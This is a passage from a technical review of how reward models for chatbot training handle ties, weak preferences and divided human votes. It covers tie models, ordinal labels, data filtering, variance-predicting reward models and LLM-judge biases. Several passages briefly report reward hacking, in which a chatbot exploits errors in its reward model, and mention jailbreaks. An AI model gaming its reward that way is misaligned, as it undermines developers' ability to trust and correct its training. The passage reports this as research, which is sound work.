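P(A preferred) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + θ exp(r_B))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) exp(r_A) exp(r_B) / [(exp(r_A) + θ exp(r_B)) (θ exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))]

The parameter θ is at least 1 and controls how common ties are. A has an even chance of winning outright when its score is ln θ higher than B's. When the scores are equal, the probability of a tie is (θ − 1) / (θ + 1), which is 33% for θ = 2 and 67% for θ = 5. With θ = 1, there are no ties and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

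Davidson's model from 1970 uses a parameter ν of at least 0:

P(A preferred) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + ν exp((r_A + r_B) / 2)]

P(tie) = ν exp((r_A + r_B) / 2) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + ν exp((r_A + r_B) / 2)]

At equal scores, the probability of a tie is ν / (2 + ν), or 33% for ν = 1. The gradient for one vote is P(A preferred) + ½ P(tie) − q, where q is 1 for A, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for B. A tie vote therefore counts as half a win, as it does with a soft label.

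Neither model can distinguish a 2-2 split from four tie votes. If the developer enters the split as a tie, the data will record that annotators found the responses equally good, although none of them did. Entering the four votes separately pushes the scores towards equality, but so do four tie votes on another pair. Because θ and ν are the same for the whole dataset, the model then predicts the same share of ties for both pairs. To distinguish them, a reward model needs something besides a single score per response, such as a variance.

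### What happens when annotators have to choose

Liu, Ge and Zhu also work out what a Bradley-Terry model learns if people follow the Rao-Kupper model but cannot vote for a tie. They assume that anyone who would have called a tie picks a response at random. If d is the true gap, the learned gap is

d + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²) exp(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−d))]

Suppose θ is 5 and A's true score is one point higher than B's. With a tie option, 35% of people would vote for A, 7% for B and 58% for a tie. Without that option, 64% would choose A, and the model would learn a gap of 0.58 instead of 1.

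| θ | Ties at equal scores | Learned gap if the true gap is 1 | Learned gap if the true gap is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0.90 | 2.80 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.58 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.36 | 1.60 |

Forcing annotators to choose never reverses the ranking, but it shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones. A gap of 0.58 correctly predicts how people vote when they have to choose, and it is too small only if the chatbot should maximise the Rao-Kupper model's scores.

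The researchers also propose correcting for the expected bias by subtracting it during training. They tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of more than 160,000 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. With θ = 5, the correction raised the accuracy of a very small model trained with DPO from 53.3% to 60.4%. For a larger model, two LLM judges preferred the corrected version in 56% and 54% of the comparisons that had a winner.

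The researchers had the same two LLM judges look for ties in HH-RLHF to use as training data. One judge found 847 and the other found 3,553. The Rao-Kupper model's advantage over ordinary DPO grew with the share of ties in the training data. But because the judges' counts differed so much and no people voted, the experiment provides little evidence about human tie votes.

### Using the strength of a preference

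Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, argue that a reward model does not need to predict ties, because the chatbot's training uses only the scores. They also point out that θ is an extra setting to tune and that the Rao-Kupper model is hard to extend to finer scales. Instead, they keep the ordinary loss and give each verdict a target, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "same".

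Training on finer labels works if the targets are right on average. For example, when 80% of people prefer A, a three-point scale is unbiased if 60% of the verdicts are "better" and 40% are "same", because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The researchers prove that, under this assumption, finer labels have the same expected loss as two-way labels and a better theoretical guarantee with limited data.

They simulated the labels by treating a strong reward model's probabilities as the truth and generating labels from them on different scales. They then trained two small models on these labels. The table gives the accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

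| Training labels | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels, including a tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie label produced most of the gain. On new pairs from the training dataset, even exact probabilities improved accuracy by less than one point over two-way labels.

In a second experiment, the training set always had 32,768 pairs, but the share of ties varied. Replacing half of the pairs with ties changed accuracy on RewardBench by about one point or less. It also greatly reduced the loss against the true probabilities, from 1.04 to 0.42 for the Llama model. The ties seem to have taught the models mainly to avoid exaggerated reward gaps. When all the pairs were ties, both models did no better than chance.

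Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, use strength differently. Their annotators compared the responses in HelpSteer2 on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", which gives each winner a strength m of 1, 2 or 3. There was no tie option, because the researchers wanted annotators to look closely at small differences. They compared three losses for a 70-billion-parameter reward model:

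| Loss | Formula | Gradient at d = 1 and m = 3 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −ln σ(d) | −0.269 | 91.5 |
| Margin | −ln σ(d − m) | −0.881 | 91.5 |
| Scaled | −m ln σ(d) | −0.807 | 92.7 |

The margin loss trains the model toward a gap larger than m, while the scaled loss counts a strong preference as several pairs. The scaled loss also did best when the researchers started from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. A pair with a strength of zero would add nothing to the scaled loss, so using this loss on split pairs whose average strength is zero amounts to discarding them.

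### Which pairs developers remove

Annotators for Meta's Llama 3 models also marked how strongly they preferred a response, on a four-point scale. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Meta treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same label and discarded pairs marked "slightly better" or "marginally better". Because this rule filters by strength of preference, it can drop a pair on which all annotators agree.

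*HelpSteer2-Preference* filtered pairs by both preference strength and annotator agreement. Three to five people scored most pairs, using negative numbers if they preferred one response and positive numbers if they preferred the other. The researchers kept the three most similar scores for each pair and removed the 10% of pairs in which these were more than two points apart. They then averaged the scores and removed the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero.

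These rules remove some pairs with a majority as well as those without one. The scale has no zero, so three judgements that include both signs span at least two points. If they span exactly two, they must be −1, −1 and 1 or the reverse, and the average rounds to zero. The rules therefore remove every 2-1 vote among three annotators and every 2-2 vote. A 3-2 vote can stay if the three annotators in the majority gave similar answers, but the two dissenting votes are then discarded.

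Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw judgements to 0.878 for the final 7,118 pairs. Much of this increase occurred because the researchers removed the judgements and pairs that lowered agreement.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 million pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million. People checked a small set using search engines and other tools, and LLM judges used the results as examples for labelling more pairs. In one check in the automatic stage, a recorded label passed if the best reward model so far gave it a probability above 50%; otherwise, LLM judges decided. Another check used a reward model trained only on human-verified labels.

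In tests on an early version of the data, adding curated pairs improved on the starting model, but adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not. Many of the discarded pairs were also useful with the winner and loser swapped. Adding these swapped pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. The original labels had therefore probably been wrong.

This filter is meant to remove wrong labels, but it can keep pairs on which people disagree. Suppose people are split 60-40 on a type of pair and each pair has one recorded vote. A reward model that favours the more popular response will accept the 60% of labels that agree with it and send the rest to the LLM judges. If the judges also favour that response, nearly all the labels left after filtering will favour it, and the next reward model will learn a much stronger preference than people have.

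### Weak preferences and divided preferences

A preference is weak if people care little which response they get, and divided if different people want different responses. In one HH-RLHF pair, the user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program. Hardly anyone would care which one they got. People could care much more whether they got 356 words of advice about a necklace or a 53-word answer.

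The table shows how four methods treat these cases. The strength filter drops every "slightly better" vote, as Llama 3's rule does. The ordinal labels are 1 for "A much better", 0.75 for "A slightly better", 0.25 for "B slightly better" and 0 for "B much better".

| Four votes | Vote share for A | Average ordinal label | Strength filter | *HelpSteer2-Preference* rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four for A, all slight | 100% | 0.75 | Drops the pair | Keep the pair |
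| Two for A and two for B, all strong | 50% | 0.5 | Keeps all four votes | Drop the pair |
| Two for A and two for B, all slight | 50% | 0.5 | Drops the pair | Drop the pair |

The strength filter would keep the pair with the sharpest conflict and drop the pair everyone agrees on. Vote shares and ordinal labels treat the two 2-2 splits the same way.

The first row also shows a problem with ordinal labels. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. But a small difference can be obvious to everyone, such as a spelling mistake in one of two otherwise identical answers. A target of 0.75 is then wrong as a prediction of the vote, though it may still be a sensible reward, because the chatbot should not get a large reward for a small improvement.

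Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, kept preferences that differed between people but removed weak ones. Participants in the UK wrote their opinions on political questions and rated statements meant to express a consensus. The reward model's input included the participant's own opinion, so opposite preferences from two people were compatible training examples. The researchers removed pairs of statements that the same person had rated equally. They also had participants rate every statement twice and removed participants whose ratings were too inconsistent.

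### The evidence for removing weak pairs

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF. They measured the strength of each preference as the average margin by which the models scored the recorded winner above the loser. They then sorted the pairs by strength and trained a new model on each tenth of the data.

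- Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on new pairs.
- Models trained on the next two tenths were right about half of the time, so they had learned almost nothing.
- Models trained on the other tenths did better than chance, although the strongest tenth did not produce the best model.

The lowest fifth probably contains many wrong labels. Its pairs had negative strengths, meaning the reward models scored the recorded loser higher than the winner. When the researchers had GPT-4 judge a separate set of pairs, it agreed with the recorded label on only 16% of those with the lowest strength, 54% of those near zero and 96% of those with the highest. Swapping the winner and loser in the lowest fifth improved the results, as it did for Skywork's discarded pairs. Only the second fifth, with strengths around zero, is evidence about weak preferences. It shows that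 a model learns little from such pairs on their own, but not that they do harm in a mixed dataset.

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested mixed datasets. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, kept the pairs with the largest score gaps in either direction, and trained a new reward model on those pairs. They then used the new model to train chatbots, and GPT-4 compared the chatbots' answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. For DPO, they measured the gaps with a DPO-trained model. The table gives the share of comparisons that the chatbots won.

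| Chatbot | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset with large gaps | Pairs kept in that subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

Filtering gained between 5 and 11 points over using all pairs, which is good evidence that it can help. These figures probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because the researchers picked the best proportion for each model from the same results. The filtered reward models were no more accurate at choosing the winner on new pairs, but they were more confident, so the benefit may have come from larger gaps between reward scores.

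Lin and colleagues attribute the result to the lack of repeated votes, which gives divisive and clear pairs the same target. They filter the data rather than collect more votes, because estimating the share of people who prefer a response can take 97 votes per pair for a margin of error of ten percentage points at 95% confidence. A project that already has several votes per pair can use the vote shares as targets, which reduces the same problem without discarding data.

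Both studies estimated preference strength with reward models trained mostly on single votes. A score gap near zero can mean that people have no preference, that they are divided, or that the model cannot score the responses reliably. The results therefore support removing a mix of all three kinds of pair, but they do not show what happens when a developer removes only pairs with split votes.

### Five ways of handling disagreement

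Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, directly compared ways of handling disagreement. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts related to gender. Each person rated five responses, using a five-point scale to show how much they agreed with statements such as "the response is toxic". The study covers 1,761 prompt-response pairs, each rated by an average of 3.1 people.

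The raters gave different answers in 85.3% of cases. This figure includes any difference on the five-point scale, so many of these items still had a majority.

The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways, converted them into preferences between responses and used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change in this score from before DPO training. The number of items with full consensus is an estimate from the overall rate of disagreement.

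| Ratings used for training | Ratings or labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings, entered separately | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded to the nearest answer | Up to 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Most common rating, with ties broken at random | Up to 1,761 | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | Up to 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only items with full consensus | About 260 | −0.039 |

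Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement reduces toxicity about 53% more than a majority vote, and that disagreement contains useful information. But they did not give the five methods equal amounts of data. The method that used all ratings had about three per item, and about 21 times as many in total as the consensus filter left. The poor result for full consensus could come entirely from its small dataset. Testing the filter itself would require comparing it with a random sample of about 260 items.

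The three methods in the middle of the table are easier to compare because each gives an item one label. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than taking the most common rating, although both hide the disagreement. It did nearly as well as using all the ratings. The experiment therefore supports using every rater's score, but it does not show that training on the disagreement itself improves the model.

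The majority vote may have done so poorly because of how the researchers broke ties. If raters choose evenly among five answers, three raters all give different ratings 48% of the time, and two raters disagree 80% of the time. In these cases, the "majority" label is one rater's answer chosen at random, which is almost the same as using only the first rater. Averaging instead turns ratings of 1, 3 and 5 into a 3. Averaging may therefore have done better largely because of items without a majority, but the researchers did not test those items separately.

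The researchers also trained on coarser versions of the scale. Toxicity fell by 0.242 on the five-point scale, 0.225 on the three-point scale and 0.198 on the two-point scale. This fits the simulated results for ordinal labels, but the two-point version left out neutral ratings and so had less data.

Lower toxicity is only one measure of success. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o mini's scores about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses, so the scores are reasonably reliable. But a chatbot can become less toxic by giving bland answers, and the raters who disagreed about the original responses did not judge the new ones.

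## Reward models that predict disagreement

A standard reward model gives each response one score, so when two responses score equally, people may be indifferent between them or sharply divided. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that has to name the best season. Hardly anyone has a preference between "Fall" and "Autumn", but many people have one between "Fall" and "Summer", and they disagree. If annotators had to choose, their votes could split evenly on both pairs.

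A model can distinguish the cases if it treats a response's score as varying from person to person. Suppose that in each of two pairs of responses, A and B have the same average score, and the gap between their scores (A minus B) is normally distributed across people, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for one pair and 2 for the other. People call a tie if their gap is within 0.5 of zero, and have a strong preference if it is more than 1.5 from zero.

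| Vote | Standard deviation of 0.5 | Standard deviation of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 0.1% | 22.7% |
| A slightly better | 15.7% | 17.5% |
| Tie | 68.3% | 19.7% |
| B slightly better | 15.7% | 17.5% |
| B much better | 0.1% | 22.7% |
| A, if people must choose | 50% | 50% |

Strong preferences make up 0.3% of the votes on one pair and 45% on the other. Plain A-or-B votes are the same for both.

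Graded votes can show whether a pair of responses divides people, but four votes are too few to show this reliably. With a standard deviation of 2, there is a 37% chance that four annotators will include at least one with a strong preference on each side. A reward model therefore has to learn from many similar pairs which kinds of response divide people.

### A mean and a variance for each response

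Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model of this kind on the individual votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It takes a prompt and one response as input and predicts a mean score μ and a variance σ². For two responses, the score gap has a normal distribution with a mean of μ_A − μ_B and a variance of

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation ρ accounts for people tending to give similar responses similar scores. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 1.41 when ρ is 0, and 1 when ρ is 0.5. The researchers set ρ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a factor they tuned on separate data. They used ρ only in training, since a new pair has no votes to calculate it from.

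The vote categories have the same boundaries as in the example. The area under the curve between two boundaries is the predicted share of that vote, and training minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the actual shares:

L = Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

Here p_k is the actual share of vote k and q_k is the predicted share. This differs from the cross-entropy loss only by a term that does not depend on the model's predictions.

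Suppose the model predicts equal means for A and B. If two annotators find A much better and two find B much better, the loss is 5.9 when the predicted standard deviation of the gap is 0.5, and 0.8 when it is 2. If all four call a tie, the losses are 0.4 and 1.6. Training therefore increases the predicted standard deviation after a strong 2-2 split and reduces it after four tie votes. In practice, the researchers added a small constant to each predicted share, which reduces the largest losses.

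They also trained a five-class model on HelpSteer2's scores from 1 to 5. It predicts the share of annotators who would give each score, so it can represent a response that half of them score 1 and the other half score 5. They used the joint probability of the scores 1 and 5 to find divisive responses.

### How well the models find divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues first checked how ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models score divided pairs. The table gives the average probability the models assigned to the response they scored higher. The last two rows include pairs on which three annotators outvoted one, so they do not isolate pairs without a majority.

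| Annotators' votes | MultiPref, trained on majority labels | MultiPref, trained on all votes | HelpSteer2, trained on majority labels | HelpSteer2, trained on all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most found the responses equal | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Preferences diverged | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

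The models were about as decisive on divided pairs as on agreed ones. In this experiment, training on every vote made the models less confident about all kinds of pair, with little difference between the agreed and the divided ones. In theory, it should bring the scores of two responses together when annotators are evenly split between them.

The researchers then measured how well each model could pick out the pairs with significantly diverging preferences. For ordinary models, they treated a small score gap as a sign of disagreement. For the mean-and-variance models, they used

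|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

with λ tuned on separate data, so that a low value means the spread is large compared with the difference in means. In the table, accuracy is the share of individual preferences the model predicted correctly. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
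| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, A-or-B votes | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded votes | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five classes | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The third row uses an earlier method, from *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), that ignores ties and the strength of preferences. Using graded votes clearly improved detection on MultiPref but barely did on HelpSteer2. It greatly improved accuracy on both.

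The ordinary models did slightly worse than chance, probably because pairs that most annotators called a tie also have small score gaps, and a search for small gaps finds those pairs first.

Even the best detection result, an AUC of 0.615, is modest. Suppose 15% of pairs strongly divide people, about the share in the MultiPref test data, and a developer sets the threshold to flag 20% of the other pairs. If the detection scores of both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, the filter catches about a third of the divided pairs, and only 23% of the pairs it flags are divided. Because the test set contains so few divided pairs, the AUC has a margin of error of about 0.07.

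*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) later found similar limits. Predicted variance rose with actual variance, but the predictions clustered in the middle and did not separate moderate from high disagreement well. Models that predicted the whole distribution of ratings often tracked the variance better than models that predicted it directly, which fits the five-class model's result.

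Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, do not assume a shape for the distribution of scores. Their model turns random noise into a score in several steps, and they repeat this 32 times per response to get a distribution. On HelpSteer2, the predicted helpfulness scores formed separate clusters for 38% of the responses whose human scores were at most one point apart, 56% of those with a gap of at least two points, and 63% of those with both low and high scores. About 43% of the responses had a gap of at least two points, so if a developer flagged every response with separate clusters, 53% of the flagged responses would have such a gap. These figures are for scores of single responses, many of which still have a majority score.

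### LLM judges and divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested an LLM judge with a widely used prompt for comparing two responses. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73% of pairs where annotators agreed, 74% where they diverged and 76% where they had strong preferences on both sides. It picked a winner in 43% of the pairs that most annotators had called a tie. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner less often for diverging pairs than for agreed ones (57% compared with 65%), but as often for pairs with strong preferences on both sides as for agreed ones.

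Naming a winner can be correct, because some of the diverging pairs have a majority. But the judge consistently favored certain kinds of response. When annotators were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses refused and only one clearly stated an inability to comply, the judge chose the other 71% of the time.

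Prompts that leave out necessary information produced a similar bias. A chatbot can respond to such a prompt by asking what the user means or by answering several interpretations at once. The judge scored answers that covered several interpretations 8.48 out of 10 on average, and requests for clarification 6.94.

The researchers then used the five-class model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores answers to real users' requests. They ran it on the answers of five leading chatbots, averaged the predicted divisiveness for each prompt, and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages, about 5% of the benchmark. In 21, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the complying answer. Another eight were unclear requests. In six of these, one chatbot asked for clarification, and it lost in five of the six.

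One of the three most divisive prompts was a request for the value of an integral in a picture, but it contained only a link to the picture. A chatbot that said it could not view images and asked the user to type the integral scored 3. Another thanked the user for the image and gave a solution, which scored 8.

The test shows that the model can help a benchmark's creators find prompts worth reviewing. It does not show how much better the model is than a random search, because it has no matching counts for ordinary prompts. It also has no human votes on these answers to confirm that people would disagree about them.

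### Why the variance is hard to learn

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain why A-or-B votes are not enough to learn both a mean and a variance. If scores are normally distributed and independent, the probability that someone prefers A is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, it is 76%. Doubling all four numbers gives the same 76%, so no number of votes can show which version is right. Adding a constant to every mean also changes nothing.

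A common scale factor would do little harm on its own, because it doesn't change which responses have the larger variance. But votes on a single pair provide even less information about variance. If the vote is even, equal means fit it whatever the variances are, and if it is uneven, it doesn't show which response is the divisive one. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the means and standard deviations predicted by an ordinary mean-and-variance model were strongly correlated, which suggests that the variance added little information beyond the mean.

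Graded votes help determine the scale of the model's scores because the boundaries between grades are fixed. If the model doubled every score, it would predict fewer ties and more strong preferences. However, the boundaries apply to the gap between two responses' scores, so they do not show how much each response contributes to the spread of that gap.

Fang and colleagues add information about single responses. Each response gets two labels, called anchors, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. This amounts to calling it bad, normal or good. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding the thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the standard normal distribution, then

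σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Two thresholds give two equations for the two unknowns. With thresholds of −1 and 1, for example:

| Bad, normal, good | Above the low threshold | Above the high threshold | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16%, 68%, 16% | 84% | 16% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 40%, 20%, 40% | 60% | 40% | 0 | 3.9 |

The researchers train the model on vote shares and anchors together. They get the anchors from models rather than people, scoring each response with an existing reward model from Skywork or with one of two DeepSeek models as a judge, then dividing the scores into three ranges. The spread the model learns from these labels may partly reflect how hard it is to predict another model's score from the text, rather than disagreement between people.

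The table compares 3-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref or on HelpSteer3, a later dataset with several annotators per pair. PPE-P is a human-preference benchmark similar to RewardBench.

| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
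| Mean and variance | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and variance, with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench by several points but made little difference on PPE-P. The other models had no access to the anchor labels, so some of the gain may come from the extra information about quality that a strong language model supplied. A Bradley-Terry model trained with the same labels would be a fairer comparison. In simulated data, where the true values are known, the method recovered both the mean and the variance.

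Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a small chatbot, and scored its answers with a larger reward model. The scores stayed high throughout training with anchors, but soon fell with majority labels or an ordinary mean-and-variance model. The researchers attribute the fall to reward hacking, in which a chatbot learns to exploit errors in its reward model. They do not report the same rapid fall for the Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares.

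### Distributions over ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a model that predicts a probability for each quality rating from 1 to 9. It takes these from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the nine digits, so it needs no new output layer. The probability that A beats B is

P(A > B) = Σ P(A gets rating s) × P(B gets a rating below s)

where the sum runs over all ratings s. Training maximises this probability for the recorded winner. A further method uses labels of bad, normal and good to steer the ratings towards 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9.

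The paper presents the distribution as a way to capture disagreement between annotators because it can have several peaks, but the loss does not reliably produce such peaks. Suppose half the votes are for A and half for B. The best fit makes each response win half the time and gives equal ratings no probability. The model can achieve this by always rating A 5 and rating B 1 half the time and 9 the other half, but ratings of 4 and 6 for B fit equally well. The votes therefore do not determine how far apart the peaks should be, just as A-or-B votes do not determine the variance in a model trained on them.

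The experiments mainly test quality ratings. Training with quality labels raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench from 81.0% to 90.9% and cut its calibration error from 10.6% to 5.2%. Calibration error here measures how closely the model's confidence matched how often it chose the correct quality level, so it doesn't show whether the model's ratings matched the spread of human opinion. The quality labels may make the model's scores more useful, but the results are not evidence that it can predict which items will have no majority.

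### Calibrating rewards with synthetic votes

Padmakumar and colleagues keep one score per response and try to make the preference probability match the share of users who would choose it. Their training data had one recorded winner per pair, so they had Llama 3 70B judge each pair ten times, with some randomness, to imitate a group of annotators. They turned these votes into a margin:

m = |votes for A − 5| / 5

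A 10-0 vote gives a margin m of 1, a 7-3 vote gives 0.4 and a 5-5 vote gives 0. The loss is −ln σ(d − m), where d is the recorded winner's lead in reward. HelpSteer2 tested the same margin loss. When d is 1, the gradient with respect to d is −0.5 for a unanimous pair and −0.27 for an evenly split one. The split pair has less influence, but training on it still increases the recorded winner's lead, whereas a soft label of 0.5 would reduce it.

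To test the method, three people estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each response in 150 pairs. The table gives the correlation between their average estimates and the reward models' predictions.

| Test pairs | Number of pairs | Ordinary reward model | With margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several correct answers | 106 | 0.572 | 0.626 |
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.802 | 0.799 |
| From datasets used in training | 100 | 0.734 | 0.749 |
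| From other datasets | 50 | 0.377 | 0.488 |

The gains appear on subjective prompts and unfamiliar data, as one would hope, but the samples are small. A correlation of 0.572 on 106 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.43 to 0.69. The targets are also three people's guesses about a population rather than actual votes from that population.

The method also does not solve the original problem of telling whether people are indifferent between two options or disagree about them. In the seasons example, it made both predictions less confident, lowering the predicted preference for "Fall" over "Autumn" from 68% to 52% and for "Fall" over "Summer" from 85% to 62%.

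### Discounting the reward

Once a reward model predicts a variance, the developer has to decide what the chatbot's training should do with it. The simplest option is to subtract a penalty from the reward, for example

reward = μ − λσ

Suppose half of all users would score a response 5 and the other half would score it 1. Its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2, so with λ = 0.4 its reward is 2.2. A response that everyone scores 2.5 would get a higher reward. This ranking makes sense if the low scores come from people who consider the first response dangerous, but if they come from people who wanted a shorter answer, the discount trains the chatbot to give everyone mediocre responses.

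*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the size of the discount instead of tuning it. For normally distributed rewards with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the discounted reward is μ − σ²/(2β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. With β = 0.1, the discount is 1.25 points for a standard deviation of 0.5 and 5 points for a standard deviation of 1.

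That derivation treats the variance as uncertainty about a single correct reward. Similarly, *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proposes choosing the response with the highest lower bound on its estimated reward. A developer might reasonably want to lower a response's score for this uncertainty but not for differences in taste, so a single predicted variance that mixes the two is a poor basis for the decision.

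Researchers have tested discounting more than any other use of the variance. *Distributional Preference Learning* reports how often reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements preferred harmful replies when given jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Discounting lowered the rate from 32.1% to 13.4% for a model that predicted a distribution over categories, with no change in its accuracy on helpfulness. For a mean-and-variance model, the rate fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points. An ordinary reward model had a rate of 25.1%, so both models preferred harmful replies more often than it did when discounting was not used.

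The gains on general benchmarks are much smaller. When choosing the best of several responses, Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations, which improved results in all nine settings they list, but by less than 0.4 percentage points each time. Fang and colleagues also found that using lower estimates of the reward led to choices that another reward model rated better. A single reward model cannot show whether the chosen responses were acceptable to people on both sides of a disagreement.

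These tests all apply the discount to finished responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses it during training, reducing rewards where annotations vary more. But its annotations are hand-crafted, so it does not test variance predicted from real human votes.

### Asking the user or serving users differently

A chatbot could ask a clarifying question when the predicted variance is high. This would help if people disagree because the prompt is unclear, as with the request to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. It would help less if they disagree about whether a request is safe to answer, and the variance does not show the cause of the disagreement. None of the studies above trained a chatbot to ask questions in response to predicted disagreement. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest an obstacle, since rewards from their LLM judge would teach the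 chatbot not to ask.

In the closest test, Wang and colleagues had their reward model withhold a decision on the 30% of pairs about which it was least certain. Its accuracy on helpfulness rose from 80.8% on all pairs to 88.1% on the rest. Their measure of uncertainty depends only on how close the preference probability is to 50%, so it does not distinguish annotators who are indifferent from annotators with opposing preferences. A Bradley-Terry model can also abstain when two scores are close, so the result does not show that predicting a distribution works better.

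A variance is not enough to serve users differently, because the developer also has to know which response suits which user. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* replaces the single reward model with a small group of them. The first model learns from the vote shares, and each further model learns from the error that remains. The aim is for the share of models that score response A higher to match the share of annotators who prefer it.

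When annotators split 2-2, a single model that always picks a winner has a squared error of 0.25, while a group of models that divides evenly has none. In tests on four datasets, groups of two to four models had a lower error than any such single model could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six models. The models also ranked new responses differently, so they were not copies of one another.

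The paper suggests that a developer could train one chatbot per reward model. The system could then show the user several answers, combine them into one, select the chatbot that fits the user's stated preferences, or pick a chatbot at random with probability proportional to its weight. The experiments test the reward models and their rankings, but not whether users are happier with any of these arrangements.

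Each model may also not represent a real group of people. Suppose half of the annotators prefer short answers and half prefer lists. The vote shares would be the same however much the two groups overlap, so a model that favours short answers with lists could describe half of the annotators or almost none of them. To find out, a project has to record which annotator cast each vote and have the same people judge both kinds of pair.

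## Testing AI systems when some items have no majority

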